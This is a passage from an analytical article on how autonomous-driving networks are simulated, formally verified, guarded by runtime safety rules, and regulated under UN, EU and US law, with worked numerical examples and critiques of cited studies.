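The other approach is a world model, a network that generates what the sensors would record next, given what they have recorded so far and what the car does. In February, Waymo (2026) presented one in *The Waymo World Model*. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar measurements (distances measured by laser) to go with the camera images.

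Engineers can describe a scene in words, place other road users in it, or send the car down a different route from the one it took. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and a broken-down truck blocking the road. None shows a truck tipping over, but videos of such accidents exist, so the model may well be able to generate one.

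Waymo describes the results as "hyper-realistic", but its evidence consists of sample scenes, without any measurement of how closely they match reality. A scene that looks realistic to a person may still change how a driving network behaves, because the network can react strongly to differences that a person would consider unimportant. A better check would be to run the driving software on a real recording and on a generated version of the same scene, and compare the planned paths. Waymo's model can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, so the company could make this comparison on any street where it has both a dashcam video and a recording from one of its own cars. It can't do so for events its cars have never encountered, which are the events the model is most needed for.

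Waymo's announcement doesn't show that the physics is right either. A model trained on videos learns what falling objects look like, but it doesn't necessarily calculate the forces on them. A car might have time to get away from a trailer that takes four seconds to fall, but not from one that takes two. Even simulators that do calculate forces can get them wrong, as the one in the J-turn study did.

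An engineer who types a description of a tornado into the model gets a scene, but not its probability. Even if the scene is perfectly realistic, it may show her that the car drives into the tornado, but not how much this adds to the car's crash risk. To estimate that, she needs outside statistics on how often cars meet tornadoes, and these can be as rough as those for tipping trucks.

### Do simulated crash rates match real ones?

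Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. The simulated human drivers in their model of Mcity had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the recorded Michigan rate of 3.00. The mix of crash types was also close to that in nearby Ann Arbor.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers designed their traffic model to reproduce real crash statistics, so some of the agreement is built in. They also compared a few simulated streets with a whole state, and there is no particular reason the two should have the same crash rate. Finally, the comparison covers how people drive around other people, and as O'Kelly and colleagues point out, recordings of human traffic don't show how people behave around self-driving cars.

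The accuracy a simulator needs depends on what the developer wants to show. Autoware's estimated crash rate was 1,000 times the human one, so even if the simulator exaggerated it tenfold, the software would still be far too dangerous to use. Showing that a car has 20% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers is much harder, because a 20% error in the simulator could produce the whole difference.

The missing events also matter more as the car gets better. Suppose a car has ten crashes per million miles, nine of a kind that the simulator can reproduce and one that it can't. At first, the simulator gives a rate of nine, which is only slightly too low. The developer then uses the simulator to eliminate 99% of the crashes it can reproduce. The car is now much safer, with a true rate of 1.09, but the simulated rate is 0.09, about a twelfth of the true one.

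Simulation can still be useful when the assumed frequencies are wrong. O'Kelly and his co-authors argue that a search can still find dangerous situations efficiently. The fault in the roundabout, for example, was worth fixing no matter how often cars edge in at that position. A developer can also recalculate the weights with different frequencies without running the drives again. If the car's risk is acceptable even when she assumes ten times as many tipping trucks, she doesn't need to know their exact frequency. But neither the search nor the recalculation can account for events that the simulator can't produce.

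Supporters of these methods don't generally propose replacing road tests with simulation. Norden and colleagues call real-world testing the "gold standard", though slow, expensive and dangerous, and think it works best for confirming what simulation has found. They concede that no search method can make up for a simulator with unrealistic images or unrealistic drivers.

A robotaxi company could give outsiders a fair test of its simulator by publishing the injury-crash rate it predicts for a new city before the service starts there. After the fleet had driven a few million miles, they could see whether the prediction was roughly right. They still could not check the simulator's predictions about deaths, because a fleet has to drive billions of miles to measure its death rate.

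### Using one simulator for training and testing

A simulator used for training doesn't need to match how often events happen on real roads. A developer can make a truck tip over on every drive if that helps the network learn, and the network may still learn something useful from a slightly unrealistic truck. To estimate risk, however, she needs a simulator that gets both the frequency of such events and the truck's behaviour right.

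Waymo seems to intend its world model for both training and testing. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes it as a way to train the driving technology on unusual situations, and so does a Google DeepMind post that Gizmodo reproduces. Waymo writes that simulating such situations creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark".

Training in a simulator rewards whatever works there, including tricks that depend on the simulator's faults. Suppose that every simulated trailer flickers just before it starts to fall. The network may learn to brake when it sees the flicker. It would then pass every test in that simulator but fail to brake for a real falling trailer, which doesn't flicker. Testing the network on simulated scenes kept out of training wouldn't expose the problem, because the trailers in those scenes flicker too.

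Lin and colleagues tested their policies on 70 street scenes that they had kept out of training, and on ten more in which other vehicles were made to cause trouble. The improvement carried over to new streets, but the same simulator produced all the images. SimLingo, which was trained entirely in simulation, responded poorly to pedestrians in real photographs, so these policies might also do worse outside the simulator.

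Waymo's position is harder to judge because its driving software and simulator were based on the same underlying model in 2025. Using Genie 3 may make the new simulator more independent of the driving software, because much of what the simulator has learned comes from general videos instead of Waymo's recordings. But if the simulator and the driving software still share much of their training, they may also make the same mistake about how a truck falls.

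Some researchers want to bring training and testing closer together. Shuo Feng, who led the *Nature* study, told Michigan Engineering (2023) that simulated road users could help with both and create a "symbiotic relationship between testing and training". Xu and colleagues recommend a continuous loop between the two, but warn that developers have to calibrate simulated data carefully so that the data don't drift from real traffic.

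Such a loop is a sensible way to fix faults. The simulated cars cause a crash, the crash becomes a training example, and the next version of the software avoids it. But if the new version then has fewer crashes with the same simulated cars, it may only have learned how those cars attack. The developer should at least retrain the simulated cars against the new version before estimating its crash rate. Better still, the final test should use a different simulator that another team has built from other data and nobody has used for training.

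Tests with real objects are the most independent check. Liu and colleagues sent a dummy child and a dummy vehicle into the path of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving, each on a robotic platform low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla stopped in time in all ten trials. Ten trials can't establish a crash rate, but they don't depend on simulating how a child looks to a camera. A developer can't tip a full-size truck towards a car thousands of times, but could stage a few falls on a closed track after using the simulator to predict how long each fall will take and what the car will do.

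## Can a driving network be proved safe, or kept within safe limits by other software?

Formal verification can show that a network is safe in situations that nobody has tested on a track or in a simulator. An engineer describes a set of inputs mathematically, and a program calculates limits that the network's output will stay within for every input in the set. If every output within those limits is safe, the network is safe for the whole set, even if the set is infinite.

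### A proof about one hidden unit

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are the brightness of two points in a picture on a scale from 0 to 1. It has one hidden unit h, and its output y is a steering angle in degrees:

$$h=\max(0,\;2x_1-x_2-0.5),\qquad y=1+4h$$

The hidden unit, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on the sum if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. Suppose that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The sum is smallest (−0.1) when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.4, and largest (0.5) when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.2. So h lies between 0 and 0.5, and y between 1 and 3 degrees. If any angle up to 4 degrees is safe, this proves the network is safe for every pair of brightness values in these ranges.

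In larger networks, the calculated limits tend to be too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these results, x₂ cancels out and leaves 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. A program that tracks only the ranges gets −4 to 4, because it ignores that the two results can't both be at their maximum at once. A better method, CROWN, expresses the limits as linear formulas in the original inputs and encloses each ReLU between two straight lines.

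CROWN's limits are never too narrow, but they can still be too wide, so if they include an unsafe angle, the engineer doesn't know whether the network can produce it. To find out, the program can split the problem into one case where a particular ReLU is on and another where it is off, and calculate tighter limits for each. Repeating this for n hidden units can create as many as 2^n cases.

### From aircraft to image networks

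In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made such proofs practical for a real application, a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers had previously checked the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this left the inputs between the values they tried unchecked.

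With 300 ReLUs there could be 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, and Katz and colleagues proved that no method is likely to be fast for every network. But their program often had to try both cases for only about a tenth of the units before the rest were settled. They proved that 42 networks would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Another property was false for 35 of 36 networks, though the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable. Some checks ran out of time, and one proof about a single network took 50 hours.

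The problems set in an annual competition show what researchers now try to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 problems, which still include the aircraft networks, now with a time limit of 116 seconds per property.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
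| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five physical quantities |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every colour value changed by up to 1/255 |
| Recognition of indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera moved by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel value to all 150,528 |

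These are the sizes of the networks in the problems the organisers set, and some of those problems may be too hard for every entrant. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof of one property for an image classifier that has about 3.8 million parameters, according to the competition's figures. The main practical obstacle to such proofs is graphics processor memory. The version of Nvidia's Alpamayo meant for cars will have about 2 billion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as that classifier.

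The programs that produce the proofs can also contain errors. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one. Some of its problems have known answers so that the organisers can catch faulty programs.

### Proofs about steering in fog and darkness

The usefulness of a proof depends on the set of inputs it covers. Most work on image networks starts from one picture and lets every pixel change independently by up to a fixed amount. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, object that such changes don't describe anything a car would meet. If the permitted change is large enough to turn a daytime picture into a night-time one, the set also includes vast numbers of speckled pictures that no camera could take, and a network may steer badly on those but still be safe at night.

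They describe a disturbance with a single number instead. In the CARLA simulator, they took two pictures from exactly the same position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, for example, and blended them:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

The fog in the picture increases from none at s = 0 to full strength at s = 1, so the program has to handle only one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces, uses CROWN to calculate limits on the steering for each piece, and takes the worst of those limits.

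Ghalan and colleagues had first tried a standard formula for fog. It produced pictures fairly similar to the simulator's, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's pictures. Pairs of real photographs didn't work either, because they came from separate drives and so differed in more than the weather. The researchers also gave up on rain, because the simulator draws it partly at random.

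The networks were small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, and controlled only the steering of a car moving at a constant 20 miles per hour. On each of two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial, the researchers trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

To decide how much steering error is acceptable, they calculated how far it would move the car sideways. A constant error Δδ (in radians) over T seconds moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L by about

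$$\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

The car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. With T = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of 0.84 degrees would use this up. The researchers compared this tolerance with the average change in steering over the whole lap, because brief errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. The strength of the disturbance could be different at every position. On the arterial, the calculation covered 133 positions in a few minutes, while test-driving every combination of just ten strengths per position would take 10^133 drives.

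The table compares the proofs with laps driven at full strength. Each distance is the farthest the car got from the middle of its lane.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.40 m, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | 0.11 m, proved | 0.26 m, proved | 0.16 m, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
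| Arterial, all conditions | 0.59 m, not proved | 0.30 m, not proved | 0.67 m, proved |

The proofs agree with the driving in ten of the twelve cases, including all six on the highway. But the researchers chose T based on when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, so some of that agreement results from the choice of T, though they report that the highway results would be the same for a fairly wide range of T. The arterial is the better test, and there the method produced a proof for the drive that used up the whole margin but not for one that stayed within 0.30 metres of the middle. Both of the arterial drives that went well without a proof, in fog and at night, were by the network trained in all conditions. That network would exceed the tolerance only if the fog or darkness changed from one position to the next in an unfavourable pattern, which no lap in the simulator can reproduce.

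Ghalan and colleagues' most interesting claim is that the method found failures between the test conditions. For the arterial network trained only in clear conditions, the average steering error was within the tolerance in fog and low sun at full strength, but exceeded it at intermediate strengths (41% for fog and 60% for low sun). The researchers say this explains why the car left its lane, but it did so on laps driven at full strength, where the average error was only 69% of the tolerance in fog and 37% in low sun. The average may have hidden errors that mattered. A network that steers one degree too far left for half a lap and one degree too far right for the other half has an average error of zero, but by the researchers' formula it would leave the lane within two seconds. The researchers have not yet driven laps at the intermediate strengths.

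A proof in this study therefore guarantees that the average steering change at the captured positions stays within a limit, but not that the car stays in its lane. The blended pictures aren't entirely realistic, since an average of day and night lacks the long shadows of dusk, but they are much closer to real conditions than speckled pixels are. The study shows that a program can check a whole range of lighting in minutes. The researchers present the method as a complement to simulation.

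### No formula for a tipping truck

In the aircraft proofs, "directly ahead" means a range of angles and distances, because those are the network's inputs. A driving network's inputs are pixels, and nobody has a formula that determines from pixels whether a picture shows a truck tipping over. So nobody can give a verification program the set of all such pictures. Koopman's complaint that engineers don't know how to write the requirements applies here too, and a faster program or a smaller network wouldn't solve the problem.

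Blending pictures doesn't help, because mixing a picture of an upright truck with one of a truck leaning at 20 degrees produces two transparent trucks instead of one truck leaning at 10 degrees.

A network that generates images could partly replace the missing formula. One problem in the 2026 competition uses a generator that turns five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle, into a small camera image of that vehicle. The verification program then needs only ranges for the five numbers, as it does for the aircraft. A developer could train a similar generator for trucks, with the angle of lean as an input. The proof would cover every picture the generator can produce, but only tests could show whether those pictures resemble what a camera records when a real truck falls.

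Guan and colleagues conclude in an August 2026 survey that the public evidence about end-to-end driving is still mainly benchmark results, not safety certificates. They expect a practical system will also need software that checks the network's plans while the car is driving.

### A rule for following distance

The simplest kind of check is an explicit rule. Mobileye proposed a set of these in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. One rule gives the minimum distance to the vehicle in front. It assumes that the vehicle in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and that the car behind keeps accelerating during its response time ρ before it brakes more gently. The car must still be able to stop in time:

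$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the vehicle in front, a the greatest acceleration during the response time, b_min the braking that the car behind can be relied on to achieve, and b_max the hardest braking expected of the vehicle in front. (If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.)

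Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 5 and b_max is 8. The first two terms give the distance covered before braking, 12.75 metres. The car then needs 67.6 metres to stop, and the vehicle in front needs 39.1. The minimum distance is 12.75 + 67.6 − 39.1, or about 41 metres. If the network plans a path that brings the car closer than this, the software overrides it and brakes.

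The rule works with any network, however opaque, because it checks only the plan and the positions of the vehicles. But the car has to detect the vehicle in front and measure its distance and speed correctly. If the car measures that vehicle's speed as 25 metres per second when it is really 20, the car needs a gap of 55 metres, and 41 is too short. The car must also be able to brake as hard as the rule assumes, which may not be possible on a wet road.

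The rule also relies on an assumption about how quickly the vehicle in front can stop. If the truck in front hits a bridge pillar and stops at once, its braking distance is zero and the car needs 80 metres. The rule doesn't cover a trailer that falls sideways from the next lane. RSS has a separate rule for sideways distance, but it assumes limits on how quickly a neighbouring vehicle moves sideways, and a falling trailer may exceed limits chosen for vehicles that are steering normally.

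### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Koopman proposed that cars deal with the long tail by detecting when a situation is unfamiliar. One way to do this is to compare the network's internal numbers for the current frame with those for the training set, and raise an alarm if they are too far apart. Another is to train several networks and check whether their outputs differ. If the situation appears unfamiliar, the car can slow down or hand over to a more cautious planner.

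Such a detector has to register that something about the scene is unusual, but it doesn't have to identify the truck. It can fail if the network's internal numbers for a leaning truck are much the same as for an upright one. It can also raise alarms about harmless things the network has never encountered, such as a new advertisement. Guan and colleagues warn that estimates of uncertainty may be unreliable in the very conditions where the car needs them, the unfamiliar ones.

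Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. At ten frames per second, a detector that is wrong about one ordinary frame in 10,000 raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If a car averages 30 miles per hour and meets a tipping truck once in 100 million miles, it will have about 12 million false alarms for each truck. The car will meet other dangers that justify an alarm, but it still can't make an emergency stop at every alarm. Slowing slightly would be acceptable, but it may not be enough to avoid the truck. Uber's engineers faced a similar problem with emergency braking that behaved erratically, and they switched it off.

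An alarm also doesn't help if the planner uses it badly, as OpenPilot's planner did in simulation when it accelerated into the car ahead.

### Choosing between two planners

Nvidia's design runs a conventional planner alongside a learned one. According to 日経ビジネス電子版, Matt Cragun of Nvidia told a conference in September 2026 that each planner generates a path, and an "arbitration layer" evaluates both in real time and picks one. Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said at the same conference that most developers now combine rules that set safety limits with an end-to-end network that assesses the situation.

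Two planners can make a system much safer if they fail in different situations. Suppose each proposes a dangerous path in one of every 1,000 difficult scenes, and their failures are independent. Both then fail in only one scene in a million. But in about one scene in 500, exactly one path is dangerous, and the arbitration layer has to pick the other. If it picks wrongly in 1% of those scenes, the car takes a dangerous path about once in 50,000 scenes. This is about 50 times less often than with either planner alone, but nearly all the remaining failures happen because the arbitration layer picks the wrong path.

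The arbitration layer needs reliable information about the scene to choose correctly. Suppose the learned planner swerves away from a tipping truck, but the conventional perception software classifies the truck as an ordinary vehicle in its own lane. If the layer relies on that software, the swerve will look unnecessary, and the layer may choose to drive straight on. The system would then lose the benefit of the learned planner in the kind of rare event that Nvidia built it for. If the layer relies on the learned network's perception instead, it can't catch that network's mistakes. Separate sensors would help, because two planners that use the same cameras can both fail in the same glare.

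### How much do these layers help?

The published account of Nvidia's talk doesn't say how often the layer overrides the learned planner or how many collisions this prevents. Mobileye's case for RSS is a mathematical argument about vehicles that keep to the rules, not a measurement of crashes on real roads. Guan and colleagues compare runtime filters, uncertainty estimates and other safeguards only in words, without figures for the crashes they prevent. Waymo's low injury rate can't settle the question, because it doesn't separate the effect of the driving network from that of any software that checks it.

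Safeguards can also do harm. Guan and colleagues point out that emergency braking may cause rear-end collisions if it triggers too often, and that an overcautious monitor can leave the car stuck, while a permissive one adds little protection. They want developers to publish what triggers each safeguard, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and traffic violations. Intervention counts matter because a safeguard can hide a planner's mistakes, much as an attentive driver can. The fleet's record may then look excellent until the network meets a situation that the safeguard doesn't cover.

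## What do laws require of training and testing?

In Europe, a government authority decides whether a carmaker has done enough test miles and simulated drives, and has good enough safeguards, to sell a car driven by a neural network. In the United States, the carmaker largely decides for itself. None of the main rules that governments had adopted by late 2026 sets a minimum number of examples, hours or miles for training. The common complaint that no law specifies how much training or testing to require is therefore justified for training, but only partly justified for testing. New UN rules require each manufacturer to set its own testing targets and defend them, and an EU regulation suggests a limit on deaths, from which one can calculate how much driving would show that a car meets it.

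### Two UN rules and when they apply

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments negotiate vehicle standards, approved two similar sets of rules for automated driving systems, each under a different treaty.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the regulation would take effect six months later, on 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the wait at roughly one month, which doesn't match the treaty notice. A country can accept the regulation but start applying it later.

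Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The vote in June established the regulation, but it doesn't bind manufacturers in any country until that country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that after the vote, each member country should begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that concludes it can't must tell the forum why in writing.

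Neither rule by itself allows driverless cars on the road. The electrive article *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out that individual countries must still issue the approvals.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The UN rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task, including those that may ask a person to take over, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of the cars in service.

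A safety management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control risk, from early development until long after the sale. Independent auditors have to check it periodically. They can find serious problems without understanding a neural network. For example, an auditor would have noticed that Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

But an audit can turn into a check that the right documents exist. The forum's experts are writing a guidance document to help authorities and manufacturers interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a July 2026 proposal to change the document's passage on how safety information travels within and outside a company. With the stated aim of streamlining the text, the proposal replaces a reference to "effective communication channels" with one only to the existence of channels.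 Auditors can check more easily that a channel exists than that it works, but a channel doesn't help prevent crashes if nobody uses it.

The safety case has to argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft from January 2026, quotes some requirements that sound absolute, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No amount of testing can show that a car will never cause a collision, so in practice the authority has to judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements.

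The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An amendment of June 2026 to the global regulation, summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools is for and identify its limitations. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if they doubt the results. This is a sensible response to errors like the impossible sideways forces in the J-turn simulator. But the researchers discovered that error only when they drove a real car, and a manufacturer can't document a limitation it hasn't noticed. It would help if authorities also asked how the manufacturer looked for limitations.

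Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report these to the authorities. Each car must also have a recorder for safety-related data. Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether an update has made a fleet more dangerous, so the authorities are looking for warning signs that occur more often. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on such signs that used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, one can tell which is which 88% of the time from the distance to the vehicle in front, and 83% of the time from the time to collision.

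These results are good but not very surprising, because cars are usually close together just before they collide. They don't yet show that a fleet with more close approaches will later cause more deaths. Koopman and Widen's doubts about using less severe crashes to predict deaths also apply to close approaches.

### Manufacturers choose how to measure coverage

The UN rules require manufacturers to measure and justify the coverage of their tests, which is the closest the rules come to specifying how much testing is needed. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation No. 185. In the safety case, the manufacturer has to explain how it chose its test situations and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD [operational design domain] coverage". The situations must include normal driving, emergencies, equipment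 failures, and conditions at and beyond the edges of the ODD. Assessors look at the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests, so good evidence of one kind can make up for a gap in another. They can reject the safety case if coverage of foreseeable conditions isn't reasonable.

The regulation accepts road testing as one of three kinds of evidence, but a manufacturer can't present a mileage total without explaining which situations the miles included. Foretellix claims that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, which is a stronger claim than the paragraphs it quotes support. Its interpretation suits its business, because it sells software for measuring coverage.

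The manufacturer chooses both the metric and the target, and the choice of metric can greatly change the result. Suppose a manufacturer describes its operational design domain by ten conditions, such as weather, light, road type and traffic density, each with four possible values. There are 4^10, or about a million, combinations. Thirty well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different conditions at least once. The manufacturer could then report 100% coverage of pairs, although the tests cover only 0.003% of the full combinations.

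Both percentages are correct, and it isn't obvious which one to use. Testing pairs would catch many faults that an engineer would miss by changing one setting at a time, such as the interaction between reversing speed and angle in the J-turn study. But 30 tests can include fewer than half of the combinations of three conditions, so they could easily miss a fault that occurs only when rain, low sun and a curve are all present. One test per situation also gives little information about how often the car fails in it. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases of a single situation, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

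The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" raises a similar problem for rare events. A single driver would meet a tipping truck about once in 8,000 years, so she could fairly call it unforeseeable, but a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week on the same mix of roads would meet about two a year. Engineers can also foresee a tipping truck without having recorded one, and the regulation calls for situations derived from expert knowledge and random sampling as well as from data. An authority could therefore insist that the tests include one. It would then have to decide whether one simulated truck is enough, or whether the manufacturer should test all 144 versions from the earlier example.

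The drafters have to limit which situations the rules list. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the rules define animals as road users, and other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. According to UNECE's record of the meeting, an annex to the draft already describes the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. The experts postponed the decision on the definition.

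Authorities may also disagree about what is reasonable, and the 1958 agreement provides for countries to recognise approvals granted elsewhere. When Switzerland asked about the competencies that the regulation demands of approval authorities, the British representative replied that only the authorities granting approvals would need them, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country that accepts an approval therefore depends on the judgement of the country that granted it. To keep interpretations consistent, the forum has set up a workshop where authorities exchange experience, and it first met on 15 October 2026. The guidance document should help too, but the forum won't vote on it before March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). By then, Regulation No. 185 will probably have been in force for more than a month.

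### The competent and careful driver

The standard in the UN rules is a human driver who is better than the average driver in most crash statistics. *UN automated driving regulation*, an analysis by the British law firm Shoosmiths, calls this standard a central principle of the rules. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words, requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

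The standard seems fair to other road users, who shouldn't have to accept a robotaxi that drives as badly as a drunk person on one trip in a hundred. But it is hard to quantify, because nobody knows how many miles careful drivers drive.

The draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer, which has to explain how it applies the standard and may combine several approaches. Under the guidance, authorities should not presume that any approach is better than the others. One company might compare crash rates, while another might simulate a careful driver in each test situation and check that its car avoids every crash the simulated driver would avoid. The second test is stricter if the simulated driver reacts faster. At 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking travels almost 19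 metres farther before braking than one who takes 0.75 seconds. A car could be safer than the slower driver but more dangerous than the faster one. Authorities should therefore examine the model of the driver as closely as the results of the comparison.

At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative said that the country's own regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. These could make it easier to compare manufacturers, though they wouldn't necessarily require a set number of tests.

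### The EU's figure of one death in 10 million hours

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out how authorities approve the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It comes closer than the UN rules to setting a numerical limit on risk. In the version adopted in 2022, manufacturers define their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the regulation gives an indicative limit of 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation. A manufacturer can use a different measure if it shows that the vehicle doesn't pose an unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

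By the rule of three, a fleet would have to operate for about 30 million hours (3 divided by 10^−7) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. A hundred test cars driving day and night would take 34 years. The regulation suggests the limit for vehicles about to enter the market, when a manufacturer has only a small test fleet, so road tests alone can't show that a new vehicle meets it.

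The equivalent distance depends on how fast the vehicles travel.

| Average speed | The limit in miles per death | Miles without a death (95% confidence) | Time for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 150 million | 450 million | 2.2 years |
| 30 mph | 300 million | 900 million | 4.3 years |
| 60 mph | 600 million | 1.8 billion | 8.6 years |

A limit on deaths per hour allows slow vehicles more deaths per mile than fast ones. Even at 15 miles per hour, the limit is stricter than RAND's figure for American drivers, which works out at one death per 92 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, it is also stricter than the British average of one per 192 million miles. At an average of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would take about 18 million hours. Even this record, the longest for driverless cars, would fall well short of 30 million hours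 without a death.

The figure is useful for stating how safe the vehicles should be. An authority can ask a manufacturer to explain how its simulations, track tests and minor crashes support the claim that deaths will be this rare. But the manufacturer can't tell from the figure how much evidence to collect, because the regulation doesn't specify a level of confidence. The calculation gives 30 million hours at 95% confidence, but only about 7 million at 50%.

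### Data quality under the AI Act

The EU also has a law that deals directly with training data, the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. It requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use training, validation (in the machine-learning sense) and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to carmakers only indirectly, because vehicles have their own approval laws. It requires the European Commission to take the duties into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Carmakers would then have to follow those rules, so the Act's effect on driving networks depends on what the Commission writes.

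Even if the duty applied directly, "sufficiently representative" wouldn't specify how much data a carmaker needs. Representative data may not even be what a developer needs for rare events, since a training set that exactly matched ordinary traffic would contain almost no tipping trucks. Based on the words "for the intended purpose", a developer could argue that data for a safe driving network should include many more emergencies than drivers normally meet. An auditor would then have to ask which situations the data represent, and the answer would be similar to the coverage argument in the UN rules.

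### The United States: certify first, recall later

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority has to approve a car before it is sold. None of these standards measures how well an automated system drives. As of March 2026, Sidley found no federal regulation comparable to the EU's rules for automated driving systems. Federal law therefore lets a company sell a driving network without first showing anyone how it was trained or tested. If the cars prove unsafe, NHTSA can open an investigation and the company may have to recall them, as Waymo did after its cars passed stopped school buses.

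The UN approach would be difficult to copy into the US system. US law requires federal safety standards to be specific and objective, so that a carmaker can tell before certifying a car whether it complies. A carmaker can measure a braking distance against a limit, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Sidley thinks the United States, which helped write the UN text and supported it, will almost certainly not turn it into federal regulation. The text could still influence what American regulators and courts consider good practice.

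Tests of particular driving skills, which NHTSA calls "behavioral competencies", would fit the American system better. These skills include keeping to a lane, changing lanes safely and responding properly to pedestrians. A standard could specify that a dummy child moves into the road at a fixed distance and speed, and that the car must stop before reaching it. Anyone could repeat the test and get a clear result.

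But a developer who knows the test can train for it. A network could learn to stop for that dummy on that kind of track and still fail to respond to children elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding laps in random traffic to their 14 prepared situations. Random tests are harder to write into an objective standard, because the same car might pass one day and fail the next. A standard could address this by specifying how the tester randomly selects situations, how many runs the car must complete and how many failures are acceptable. It would then require a set amount of testing, which none of the UN or EU rules does.

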